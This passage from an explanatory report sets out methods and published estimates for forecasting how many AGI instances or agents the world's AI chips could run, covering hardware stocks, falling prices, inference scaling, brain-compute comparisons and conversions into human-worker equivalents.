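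Multiplying each chip's rating by the number of chips gives total inference capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales to get the growth rates from the first section, 4.6-fold for agent workloads and 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. On average, chips could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work per H100e as a year earlier.

Faster memory probably explains only part of this. Sevilla estimates that the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year and their compute 3.4-fold, which would account for a 1.2-fold gain. Much of the rest may come from racks that link dozens of chips closely enough to run one large model together, and from chips with more memory. A GB300 rack, for example, has about 50 percent more memory than a GB200 rack.

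NVIDIA reports that a GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. This figure is a seller's best case and measures agents per unit of power rather than per FLOP. But it suggests that replacing Hopper chips with racks of linked chips explains much of the gap.

Capacity per H100e is unlikely to keep rising 1.8-fold a year, which would make a forecast based on H100e nearly six times too low after three years. As memory improves, arithmetic becomes the limit again, and Sevilla expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow only as fast as compute in the long run. A forecaster should therefore start from the newer chips' measured performance and then assume that capacity grows with H100e.

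### The price of a fixed capability

Many forecasters start from prices instead of chips because AI companies publish their prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, it uses the price of the cheapest model that could reach that score. The price is per question, so it falls when tokens get cheaper or when a model needs fewer of them.

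The price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, an exam in graduate-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

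The price of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. It also falls faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold).

Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall disagreed widely, partly because estimates based mostly on newly reached milestones give the highest rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a decline of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone, with the fastest drops all in the most recent year.

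### Price and cost

A price includes the seller's margin, which can change without any change in technology:

> Price = cost of serving ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Kimi K2.6 sells for $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 for 7.5 times as much. Sevilla guesses that OpenAI earns a 50 percent gross margin while Moonshot sells Kimi nearly at cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6.

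Shrinking margins can also explain some of the fall in prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a capability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. If a company starts by charging four times its costs, competition alone can cut the price fourfold. In a year when the price falls 13-fold, better technology would then account for only about threefold. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, worried that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, in which case prices would have fallen faster than costs.

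However, Sevilla expected a shortage of chips to raise the price of tokens from large models, because demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply.

The number of instances depends on how many chips each one needs, so forecasters should use prices only as a check. They also need to avoid counting cheaper hardware twice. Prices fall partly because chips do more calculation per dollar, and a projection of the chip stock in H100e already includes that improvement.

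With these cautions, prices give a rough dollar cost for an instance. Sevilla calculates that $300 pays for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, plus the input that a coding agent reads to produce them. An instance writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day, so it costs about $260 a day, or $95,000 a year. The same output from Kimi K2.6 costs about $19,000 a year. A developer running its own model would avoid the profit margin in these prices, but it would give up the revenue from renting those chips to customers.

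### The first AGI will be a frontier model

The first AGI will be the most capable model of its time, so a forecaster estimating its cost needs to know how the cost of running the best available model changes. Dividing the $95,000 by 13 for each year until AGI gives the cost of a fixed level of capability instead. After three years the result is $43, which is the price in 2029 of an agent as capable as Claude Opus 4.7, an old capability by then. There are three main views about how the cost of running the best model changes.

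On one view, the compute needed to run one instance rises because better models are bigger. In the example where AGI arrives at the end of 2029, training runs use 36 times as much physical compute as at the end of 2026. Under the scaling law, the best model for that much compute is about five times as large, so it takes five times as much arithmetic per token.

On another view, the cost stays about flat because developers find ways to run each generation more cheaply, such as activating a smaller share of the weights, using lower-precision numbers or compressing the stored context. Some past prices fit this view well. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a quarter to a sixth of GPT-4's price, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2, though both were better than the models before them.

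The evidence since then is less favourable. GPT-5.5 costs much more than Kimi K2.6, which was about as capable as the leading model of eight months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. This may not show up in the price per token, because a model can use far more tokens at the same price. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, an agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task.

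The third view is that the compute needed to run one instance will rise steeply, because new capabilities will come mainly from letting models reason for longer. The estimated number of instances depends heavily on which view is right. In the slower projection, the world's chip stock grows about sevenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029.

| Cost of the best model | Compute for a piece of work, relative to 2026 | Work the world's chips can do, relative to 2026 |
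|---|---|---|
| Rises with model size | 5 times | 1.4 times |
| Stays flat | the same | 7 times |
| Rises a hundredfold with longer reasoning | 100 times | 0.07 times |

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce the number of instances running at once. If a model reasons for 100 times longer before it answers, the same number of copies can run, but each one finishes a hundredth as much work. If it instead makes 100 attempts in parallel and picks the best, 100 sessions do one job, so the chips deliver the same amount of useful work as in the first case.

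### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of running one instance would rise steeply if developers improved models by using more compute on each task. Earlier forecasts assumed that the training chips could run a vast number of copies, millions by Dario Amodei's estimate. But if developers scale inference a hundredfold, the new model can at first do only 1 percent as many tasks as it could if the same capability had come from training.

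Ord uses a rule of thumb to compare the two routes:

> Gain in effective compute = gain from pretraining × (gain in inference compute)^0.7

A developer could improve a model by training it with ten times as much compute. The model would be roughly three times as large, but the bigger training cluster could still run more than three times as many copies. Getting the same improvement from reasoning takes about 27 times as much inference compute, and the cluster stays the same size, so it can do only about one twenty-seventh as much work.

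Each tenfold increase in inference can also raise the cost of a task up to tenfold. Ord concludes that the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. That would reduce their immediate effect on the world and give researchers and governments some time to study them. At the price above, a hundredfold increase would raise the daily cost from $260 to $26,000. An AGI at that price would have to do the work of dozens of professionals to be worth using for ordinary jobs.

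Ord also identifies limits to the argument. Many methods of scaling inference stop helping after a certain point, though developers keep pushing that point back. Long reasoning helps most when a model can check its answer, as in mathematics and programming. Developers can also reserve long reasoning for hard problems, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every problem. If an agent needs a hundred times the compute on one step in twenty and the normal amount on the rest, its average compute per step rises about sixfold.

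Developers can also use long reasoning during training and teach a new model to reach the same answers directly. This would move much of the compute from running the model to training it, a possibility Ord discusses at length. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 shows that developers already use a great deal of inference in training, but that training also teaches models to think for longer, so it's unclear whether this shift will happen.

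### What prices in 2026 show

Prices for newly reached capabilities support the first half of Ord's argument. They fall at a rate of 75-fold per year just after a model reaches a new score, so the first model to get there is extremely expensive compared with those that soon follow. Some of that premium was probably profit, but it is hard to believe that all of it was. If it were, the drop from 30 cents to 0.04 cents would mean that o3 sold for more than 700 times its cost.

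The same figures also show that the expensive period can be short. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepted in a reply to Ord that reinforcement learning works largely by getting models to think for longer. But Denain pointed out that newer models matched older ones with much less reasoning on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and estimated that overall costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

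Suppose the first AGI costs 100 times too much for ordinary work. If its cost falls fivefold a year, it becomes affordable in just under three years. With a tenfold annual fall, it takes two years. On Roodman's curve, where the rate of decline starts at 75-fold a year and slows steadily to 4.7-fold after two years, it takes about 16 months. A developer that keeps its lead might keep prices high for longer, but its own costs would still fall.

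Those rates may overstate how fast the cost of running AGI will fall, because benchmark questions are short and their answers are easy to check. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, who goes by Mira, argued that finished work also requires retries, checks and human approval, and that the cost of all this probably falls much more slowly. A small model can also match an older one's exam score without matching its work on a week-long project. Nobody has yet published a comparable series for the cost of long tasks.

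If the first AGI arrives around 2029, a reasonable central assumption is that it will use about six times as much compute per task as the best models did in 2026, with a range from no increase to a hundredfold increase. The increase is sixfold if efficiency gains cancel the growth in model size and agents use their longest reasoning on only one step in twenty. With seven times as many chips as in 2026, the world could at first do only slightly more work with AGI than it could with that year's frontier models. Within a year, the same chips could do several times as much work as the compute needed per task falls.

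## Converting instances into human workers

Forecasters can convert AI output into human-equivalent workers by comparing it with how fast people think, or by counting the tokens the AI needs for a job of known length. A third method divides the available compute by an estimate of the brain's computing power. For the same chips, the answers can differ by a factor of hundreds, or by many millions if the forecaster uses a high brain estimate.

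Epoch AI tried all three methods on OpenAI in its October 2025 study of digital workers, which makes it a good worked example.

### OpenAI's daily output

One of the study's two estimates of GPT-5's output is based on OpenAI's compute. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalent chips and used 44 percent of them, or 480,000, for inference. At realistic utilisation, those chips do about 10²⁵ FLOP of useful work a day. GPT-5 probably has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. That gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

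The other estimate started from the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT was sending each day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Software built on OpenAI's models might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion. Google's models processed more than 30 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, which suggests the estimate is about the right size, though Google's total may include text that its models only read.

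Both inputs have since changed. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI's inference compute at the end of 2025 are about 1.8 times as high as the study's. According to Quilici and colleagues, chat messages have also become a poor guide to traffic because long agent sessions now dominate it. Neither change affects how the three conversions compare.

### Matching thinking speed

Dividing 19 trillion by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a workday, at 380 words a minute, gives about 80 million workers.

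The result depends on which human activity the forecaster picks. People read at about 240 words a minute, which would give 124 million workers, and type at about 50, which would give nearly 600 million.

A bigger problem is the assumption that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. A model may write thousands of tokens to rule out an idea that an expert would dismiss at a glance, so the assumption can overstate how many human workers an instance equals. It understates the number in translation, because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the same job.

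### Counting tokens per task

The task-based method avoids this assumption by measuring finished work. GPT-5 used 0.8 million to 8 million tokens to do a human workday's worth of METR's software tasks, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

The midpoint of this range on a log scale is 7.5 million, already close to Epoch AI's blended median of 7 million. Accounting for thinking speed therefore barely changes the central estimate, but it makes very high counts more plausible, which helps explain why the 90 percent interval extends to about 300 million.

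Forecasters should prefer this method when they have the data. But the data cover software tasks that current models can finish, and an AGI would also do jobs that no model can do yet, so forecasters have to guess how many tokens those jobs will take. Forecasters who have already added compute per task to allow for longer reasoning should not also raise the number of tokens per task, because that would count the longer reasoning twice.

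### Dividing by the brain

The usual figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), an Open Philanthropy report that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

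In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith explains the main calculation, which counts the signals that pass between brain cells:

> Brain FLOP/s ≈ number of synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. In a simple model, it takes about 1 FLOP to calculate how a signal affects the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The compute needed for learning plausibly fits within that range too. Other kinds of signalling are mostly slower, less precise or less common, so Carlsmith expected them to add little.

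OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough for 116,000 brains at Carlsmith's figure. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million workers, but the correct ratio is only 60 to 70. Part of the remaining gap arises because the brains run around the clock, while the workers work eight hours a day. The same compute would cover about 350,000 eight-hour workdays, one twentieth of 7 million.

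Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue for a much higher figure, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain. They multiply the usual estimate by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complex than the simple model assumes. In one experiment, researchers needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of a single brain cell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then multiply by about 100 because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. It can fire about 100 times a second, so they count 100 computations a second instead of one. All of OpenAI's inference chips in the study could run one human-level mind at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about a tenth of one at 10²¹.

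The table puts all the conversions on the basis of an eight-hour workday.

| Conversion | Needed for one workday | Workers from OpenAI's chips | Workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 165 |
| Task-based, low token use | 800,000 tokens | 24 million | 50 |
| Task-based, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million | 5 |
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 350,000 | 0.7 |
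| Brain at 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 or 4 | 0.000007 |

The two brain estimates differ mainly over how much of a neuron's activity an AI would have to reproduce. Carlsmith knew of the single-neuron experiment and accepted that it could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one in detail may be unnecessary. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, adds that large parts of the brain run the body or process the senses, and that people born with only one hemisphere can function normally. Shiller suggests that the parts needed for a mind might require only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

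Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also accept that an AI could need far less compute than a brain. A call-centre worker's brain runs its visual areas and sense of smell during every call, while an AI doing the same job could do without them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore spread their probability evenly over requirements from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more.

Their larger argument is about cost. They say AGI would have to cost less than $25 an hour to do most human work. They assume an H100 delivers 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s for $2.50 an hour, so running one brain's worth of compute would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expect chips to become only 10 to 100 times more cost-effective by 2043, so most of the saving would have to come from AGI that needs much less compute than a brain. They put the chance of getting below $25 by then at 16 percent, assuming someone has already worked out how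 to build and train an AGI.

GPT-5 had met that price on some tasks by 2025. At $10 per million tokens, a software task that takes an engineer an hour cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. The compute for such a task, averaged over that hour, is between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is 6 to 360 times less than Carlsmith's figure and at least 600,000 times less than 10²⁰.

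An AGI must do much more than debug software, and the remaining tasks could take more compute per hour of human work. But for the higher brain estimate of 10²⁰ to be right, they would have to take roughly a million times as much as the tasks GPT-5 could do. Even a steep increase in reasoning time might raise the requirement only a hundredfold, so the higher estimate is a poor basis for a central forecast.

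Carlsmith's figure is more useful for a cautious, low count, because it is an estimate of how much compute would be enough, and better software might need less. It also suits forecasts of an AGI that works differently from a language model and has no tokens to count. However, Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, so the forecaster should divide the compute that chips deliver in practice, not their peak speed, by the brain figure. With peak speed, OpenAI's 480,000 H100e would seem to match nearly a million brains instead of 116,000.

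### Working hours and speed

An AI can run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. Multiplying the number of instances running at one moment by 4.2 adjusts for these longer hours, if there is enough work to keep the instances busy all week. Epoch AI's figures need a smaller adjustment because they divide a full day of tokens by eight hours of human work, which already accounts for nights. Adding weekends would raise 7 million workers to 9.8 million.

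Forecasters can make a similar mistake with speed by counting it twice. Suppose a developer runs a million instances at 50 tokens a second each, six times the speed of human thought. Multiplying a million by 6 for speed and by 4.2 for longer hours gives about 25 million workers. Dividing the week's total of about 30 trillion tokens by the 1.2 million that a person thinks in five workdays also gives 25 million, because the total already reflects how fast each instance runs. Multiplying that result by six because "AIs think faster" would give 150 million workers.

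In the task-based method, the speed of each instance does not affect the result. If a workday of tasks takes 2.5 million tokens, the same 30 trillion tokens are equivalent to the work of 2.4 million people.

Speed still affects how soon a project finishes. An instance that works six times as fast as a person can do a 40-hour week's work in under seven hours, while six people may be no faster than one if each step depends on the last. Forecasters should state the speed alongside the number of workers, without multiplying the two.

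### Failures and uneven ability

An AI that often fails needs more tokens for each job it completes:

> Tokens per finished job = (tokens per attempt + tokens for checking it) ÷ success rate

If half the attempts fail, a finished job takes two attempts on average. Ignoring the resources spent on checking, this cuts an estimate of 7 million workers to 3.5 million. This assumes a second try has the same chance of success as the first. If the model fails at the same jobs every time, retries only waste tokens, and the forecaster should count those jobs as ones the AI cannot do.

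When people have to check AI work, their time can limit the number of digital workers more than compute does. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt at an hour-long task, and half the attempts fail. Each finished task then takes 20 minutes of human time, so one supervisor can keep up with three digital workers. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies have on the order of 10,000 employees. If all of them checked work full-time, they could supervise about 30,000 digital workers. A workforce of millions would need AIs that reliably check their own work, or jobs where a computer can test the result.

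Most jobs mix tasks that take an AI few tokens with tasks that take many. Suppose half of a job's hours go to translation, at 20,000 tokens an hour, and half to debugging, at a million. An average hour of the job then takes 510,000 tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would cover about 4.7 million workers on eight-hour days. The same tokens would cover about 119 million workers who only translated or 2.4 million who only debugged. Averaging those two numbers would wrongly give 61 million workers for the mixed job.

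The tasks that take the most compute therefore largely determine the count. If an AI cannot do some part of a job at all, it cannot fill the job alone, however little compute the other parts take.

### When one agent starts others

Instances are harder to count when an agent splits its work among sub-agents, as many coding agents do. For example, an agent might use 1 million tokens to do a person's workday of tasks. A newer version might start 20 sub-agents and finish much sooner, but use 3 million tokens because the sub-agents repeat some of one another's reading. The job would then involve 21 sessions instead of 1, even though the same chips could support only a third as many workers.

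A forecast of labour should treat the whole group as one system and count all the tokens it uses for a job. The forecast is then the same whether a developer describes the system as one agent or as 21. Someone planning security might prefer to count every session that can act separately, since each could misuse its access. Estimates of chip memory should also count sessions, because each sub-agent needs room for its own context.

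### Counting digital minds

Shiller's January 2026 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities instead estimates how many AI systems people might have reason to treat as having rights or welfare. Shiller calls them digital minds and identifies them by visible traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system need not have every trait, and the definition leaves open whether any digital mind is conscious.

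Shiller counts digital minds by role or relationship, regardless of how much hardware they use. If one model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, it counts as a hundred digital minds. An AI that writes software all day but has no lasting personality might not count at all.

Shiller based one forecast on the likely demand for virtual friends, assistants, robots and other products. Adding up the median forecasts for each product gives about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The means are far higher (265 million for 2030, for example) because they include small chances of enormous numbers.

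A second forecast starts from the supply of chips. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world has 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s of AI compute in 2030 and uses 0.01 percent of it for digital minds. That share could run 44 million minds if each needs as much compute as a small language model producing 100 tokens a second, but only about 62,000 if each needs as much as Carlsmith estimates for the brain.

These figures cannot be treated as numbers of workers, partly because many digital minds would be idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week. A hundred million of them would together run for 600 million hours a week, as many hours as 15 million full-time jobs or about 3.6 million instances running around the clock.

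## Calculating the number of instances: published estimates and a worked example

The earliest estimates of the number of AGI copies start from the chips that trained the AGI. When training ends, the developer can use those chips to run the finished model, and two facts about the training run are enough to estimate how many copies the chips could support.

### Reusing the training chips

Training takes about three times as much compute per token as generation, so the compute that trains a model on D tokens can generate 3 × D tokens with it, whatever the model's size. If the training run lasts T seconds, the same chips, working equally efficiently, can therefore generate:

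> Tokens per second = 3 × D ÷ T

The forecaster doesn't need to know how many chips the developer used or how fast they were, which companies often keep secret.

GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens over 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so the same chips could have generated about 3 × 13 trillion / 8.2 million ≈ 4.75 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second each, they could have run about 475,000 copies of GPT-4.

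In 2023 Tom Davidson estimated 300,000 instances using a longer calculation. Davidson assumed that GPT-4 was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires chips that deliver 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of that size suits a model with about 500 billion parameters, which needs 10¹² FLOP per token. The same chips could therefore process 3 million tokens a second. These assumptions imply 10 trillion training tokens instead of 13 trillion and a run 20 days longer, which together account for the whole gap between 300,000 and 475,000.

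Davidson then supposed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Training compute would rise a hundredfold and compute per token only tenfold, so the training chips could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. This matches the reuse rule, under which the number of copies grows with the amount of data if training runs stay the same length.

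### Where the reuse rule breaks

Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. Training at 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed equals 20 percent of its 8-bit speed, whereas chips running agents with long contexts reach perhaps 2 to 10 percent of the 8-bit speed. That two- to tenfold drop would reduce the 475,000 copies of GPT-4 to between about 50,000 and 240,000. The lower rate already includes the work of reading long inputs, so deducting that work separately would count it twice.

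Memory can also limit the number of copies before arithmetic does. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, and one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens a second with it. By arithmetic alone, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second, or 50 on each chip. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy would get less than 1.6 gigabytes, because the weights also take up space. Even at the 35 kilobytes per token that the newer Kimi K2.6 uses, 1.6 gigabytes holds only about 46,000 tokens of context, and an agent on a long task may need several times that.

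D and T should come from the same stage of training, which is easy to get wrong when a developer also uses reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 20 trillion tokens for 50 days, then spends another 50 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips. Dividing 3D, or 60 trillion tokens, by the full 100 days gives 6.9 million tokens a second. The right answer is 13.9 million, because the chips processed the 20 trillion tokens in the first 50 days.

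### Four early estimates

Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training took 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a copy would use 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so the training compute could run about 320 million copies for a year.

Davidson's estimate of 300,000 copies is a thousand times lower than Karnofsky's, even though it assumes each copy uses only a tenth as much compute (10¹³ FLOP/s). The difference comes from the size of the training run, because Karnofsky was counting copies of a future AI that might take 30,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-4.

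The same calculation gives enormous counts when AGI is very hard to train. In a 2023 example, Davidson supposed that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, and that developers use another 10³⁶ FLOP in the same year to run AGIs that improve AI software. That is enough for about 3 trillion AGIs. The example assumes 10³⁷ FLOP are available that year, about 8 million times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do in a year at full speed. Most of that compute would therefore have to be effective compute from better algorithms, and the count holds only if those algorithms reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them.

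Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in June 2024 that the chips available for inference when AGI arrived, around 2027, could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. His estimate differs from Davidson's mainly in assuming that the cost per token would stay flat, whereas Davidson expected it to rise with model size. Aschenbrenner noted that GPT-4 cost less per token in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. He also argued that if half the growth in effective compute (on a log scale) comes from algorithms, and those algorithms also make models cheaper to run, the savings cancel the added cost of running a larger model.

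The two estimates differ less in tokens per second than in number of copies. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, so 100 million human-equivalents produce about 170 million tokens a second. Davidson's 30 million copies of GPT-6 produce 300 million a second.

Aschenbrenner's assumed human pace of 100 tokens a minute is low. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, which at that pace already equalled the thinking of more than 130 million people. Epoch AI assumes that humans think at roughly 500 tokens a minute, which would reduce Aschenbrenner's 100 million human equivalents to 20 million.

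In October 2024 Dario Amodei predicted that the cluster used to train a powerful AI, at the size expected by about 2027, could then run millions of instances of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Larger models are slower and newer chips are faster, and Amodei thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far. His estimate differs from Aschenbrenner's mostly because he gives the number of instances and their speed separately. Multiplying the two gives at least tens of millions of human-equivalents.

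### How compute per token changes the count

The reuse rule depends on the amount of training data, and nobody knows how much an AGI will need. Forecasters therefore assume how compute per token changes as training runs grow.

The choice can change the estimated number of instances by a factor of nearly a million. Epoch AI once projected that the electricity supply would allow a training run of about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days would take chips with a combined output of 2.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. The table shows how many copies those chips could run at 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second each.

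| Assumption about the cost of running the model | Copies |
|---|---|
| Training compute ÷ compute per token stays at GPT-3's ratio | 7,800 |
| Training compute ÷ compute per token stays at GPT-4's ratio | About 500,000 |
| Parameters and data grow equally, with 20 tokens per parameter | 21 million |
| One copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as a brain might | 22 million |
| Compute per token stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |

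Keeping GPT-3's ratio gives the same 7,800 copies for a training run of any size. Under the reuse rule, a fixed ratio means a fixed amount of training data. This count is much too low because GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion tokens, and developers have since used far more. The count with GPT-4's ratio is too low for the same reason.

The estimate of 6.1 billion copies starts from ChatGPT's traffic. In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the service had 13 million daily users, each making about 15 requests a day and getting 2,000-token answers. Doubling the users to allow for growth by August 2024 gives 9 million tokens a second, the output of about 680,000 copies. The forecaster then multiplies by 9,000, the ratio of the 2030 training run's compute to GPT-4's.

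That assumes the new model needs no more compute per token than GPT-4. But if the model doesn't grow, all the additional training compute has to go into data, and the developer would need about 10¹⁷ tokens. Reinforcement learning could supply some of them. The developer would probably build a larger model too, so each copy would need more compute to run.

Growing parameters and data equally is the most defensible of the five assumptions. It gives a model with 40 trillion parameters trained on 800 trillion tokens. At 13 tokens a second, this model uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the number of instances nearly matches the estimate based on the brain. The agreement is a coincidence and shouldn't make either estimate more convincing.

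An AI may also need more tokens than a person to do the same job. A forecaster can allow for this with a term for capability per token, which is 1 if the AI needs as many tokens as a person and 0.001 if it needs a thousand times as many. The term belongs in the top line:

> Human-equivalents = compute × capability per token ÷ compute per copy at human pace

A forecaster can easily put the capability term in the denominator by mistake, beside the compute per copy. A fall in capability from 1 to 0.001 would then raise a count of 20 million to 20 billion, when the correct answer is 20,000. Forecasters can test any new term by making the AI worse and checking whether the count falls.

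### Counting agents from memory shipments

Epoch AI's most recent count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), starts from hardware that suppliers are already making. It estimates how many agents could run on all the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. An agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

> Agents = GB300-equivalents that the memory supply allows × agents per GB300

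Projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, give the number of chips for the three years, expressed as Nvidia GB300s.

Those chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once with the most capable models of 2026, according to the full study's range as reported by Elliot Stewart in the October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*. The range for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 30 to 60 million. Running nonstop, 30 to 170 million agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

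The count is much higher for models that need less compute. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. These comparisons don't account for how fast the agents work or how much of their work is usable.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 can run 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used that public benchmark result, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300-equivalents. A GB300 has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB200, which is 2.5 H100e, so the total would be about 84 million H100e.

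That figure is a little lower than the projections from sales and spending. A stock of 90 to 140 million H100e at the end of 2027 would include about 83 to 133 million shipped over the three years, so the memory method agrees with the bottom of that range. Most of the chips did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when, according to Sevilla, there were only 1.5 million GB300s and 1.9 million GB200s.

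The reconstruction also shows how much more compute a frontier agent uses than a cheaper one. With 33 million GB300-equivalents, 30 to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents would mean only one or two per chip, compared with more than 57 per chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of model therefore affects the estimated number of agents far more than any plausible error in the number of chips.

Applying the GB300 figure to a stock made up largely of older chips would overestimate the number of agents. An H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, runs only 1.4 DeepSeek agents, and the GB300 runs about 16 times as many per H100e. The GB300 result also depends on careful tuning. Nvidia submitted the set-up itself, and Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark and checks vendors' entries, saw set-ups for the DeepSeek model improve almost daily after the model's release.

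Estimating the number of agents from electric power is riskier. Wccftech also gives 61,400 agents per megawatt, which implies less than 1 kilowatt for each GB300. Epoch AI allows about 2.1 kilowatts for a GB200 with its surrounding equipment. Multiplying Wccftech's figure by a data centre's total power would therefore give more than twice the true number of agents.

Even the figures for past memory shipments are partly estimates. Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the H100 and H200, which have different amounts of memory, so Epoch AI estimates the switch from one to the other with a curve fitted to six public data points. Li and Bye count chips when suppliers ship them, although a shortage of data centres could delay their use. Their totals also assume that all of this capacity runs AI instances, with none used for training or experiments.

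Whether customers would pay for so many agents is uncertain. Li and Bye calculate that AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20 percent of the compute earned money at current prices. If revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would pay for only 4 to 8 percent of the compute at current prices. Duane McMullen, a reader of the article, objected that prices for a given capability have been halving every quarter. Lower prices would let customers buy more agents for the same money, but each agent would earn less.

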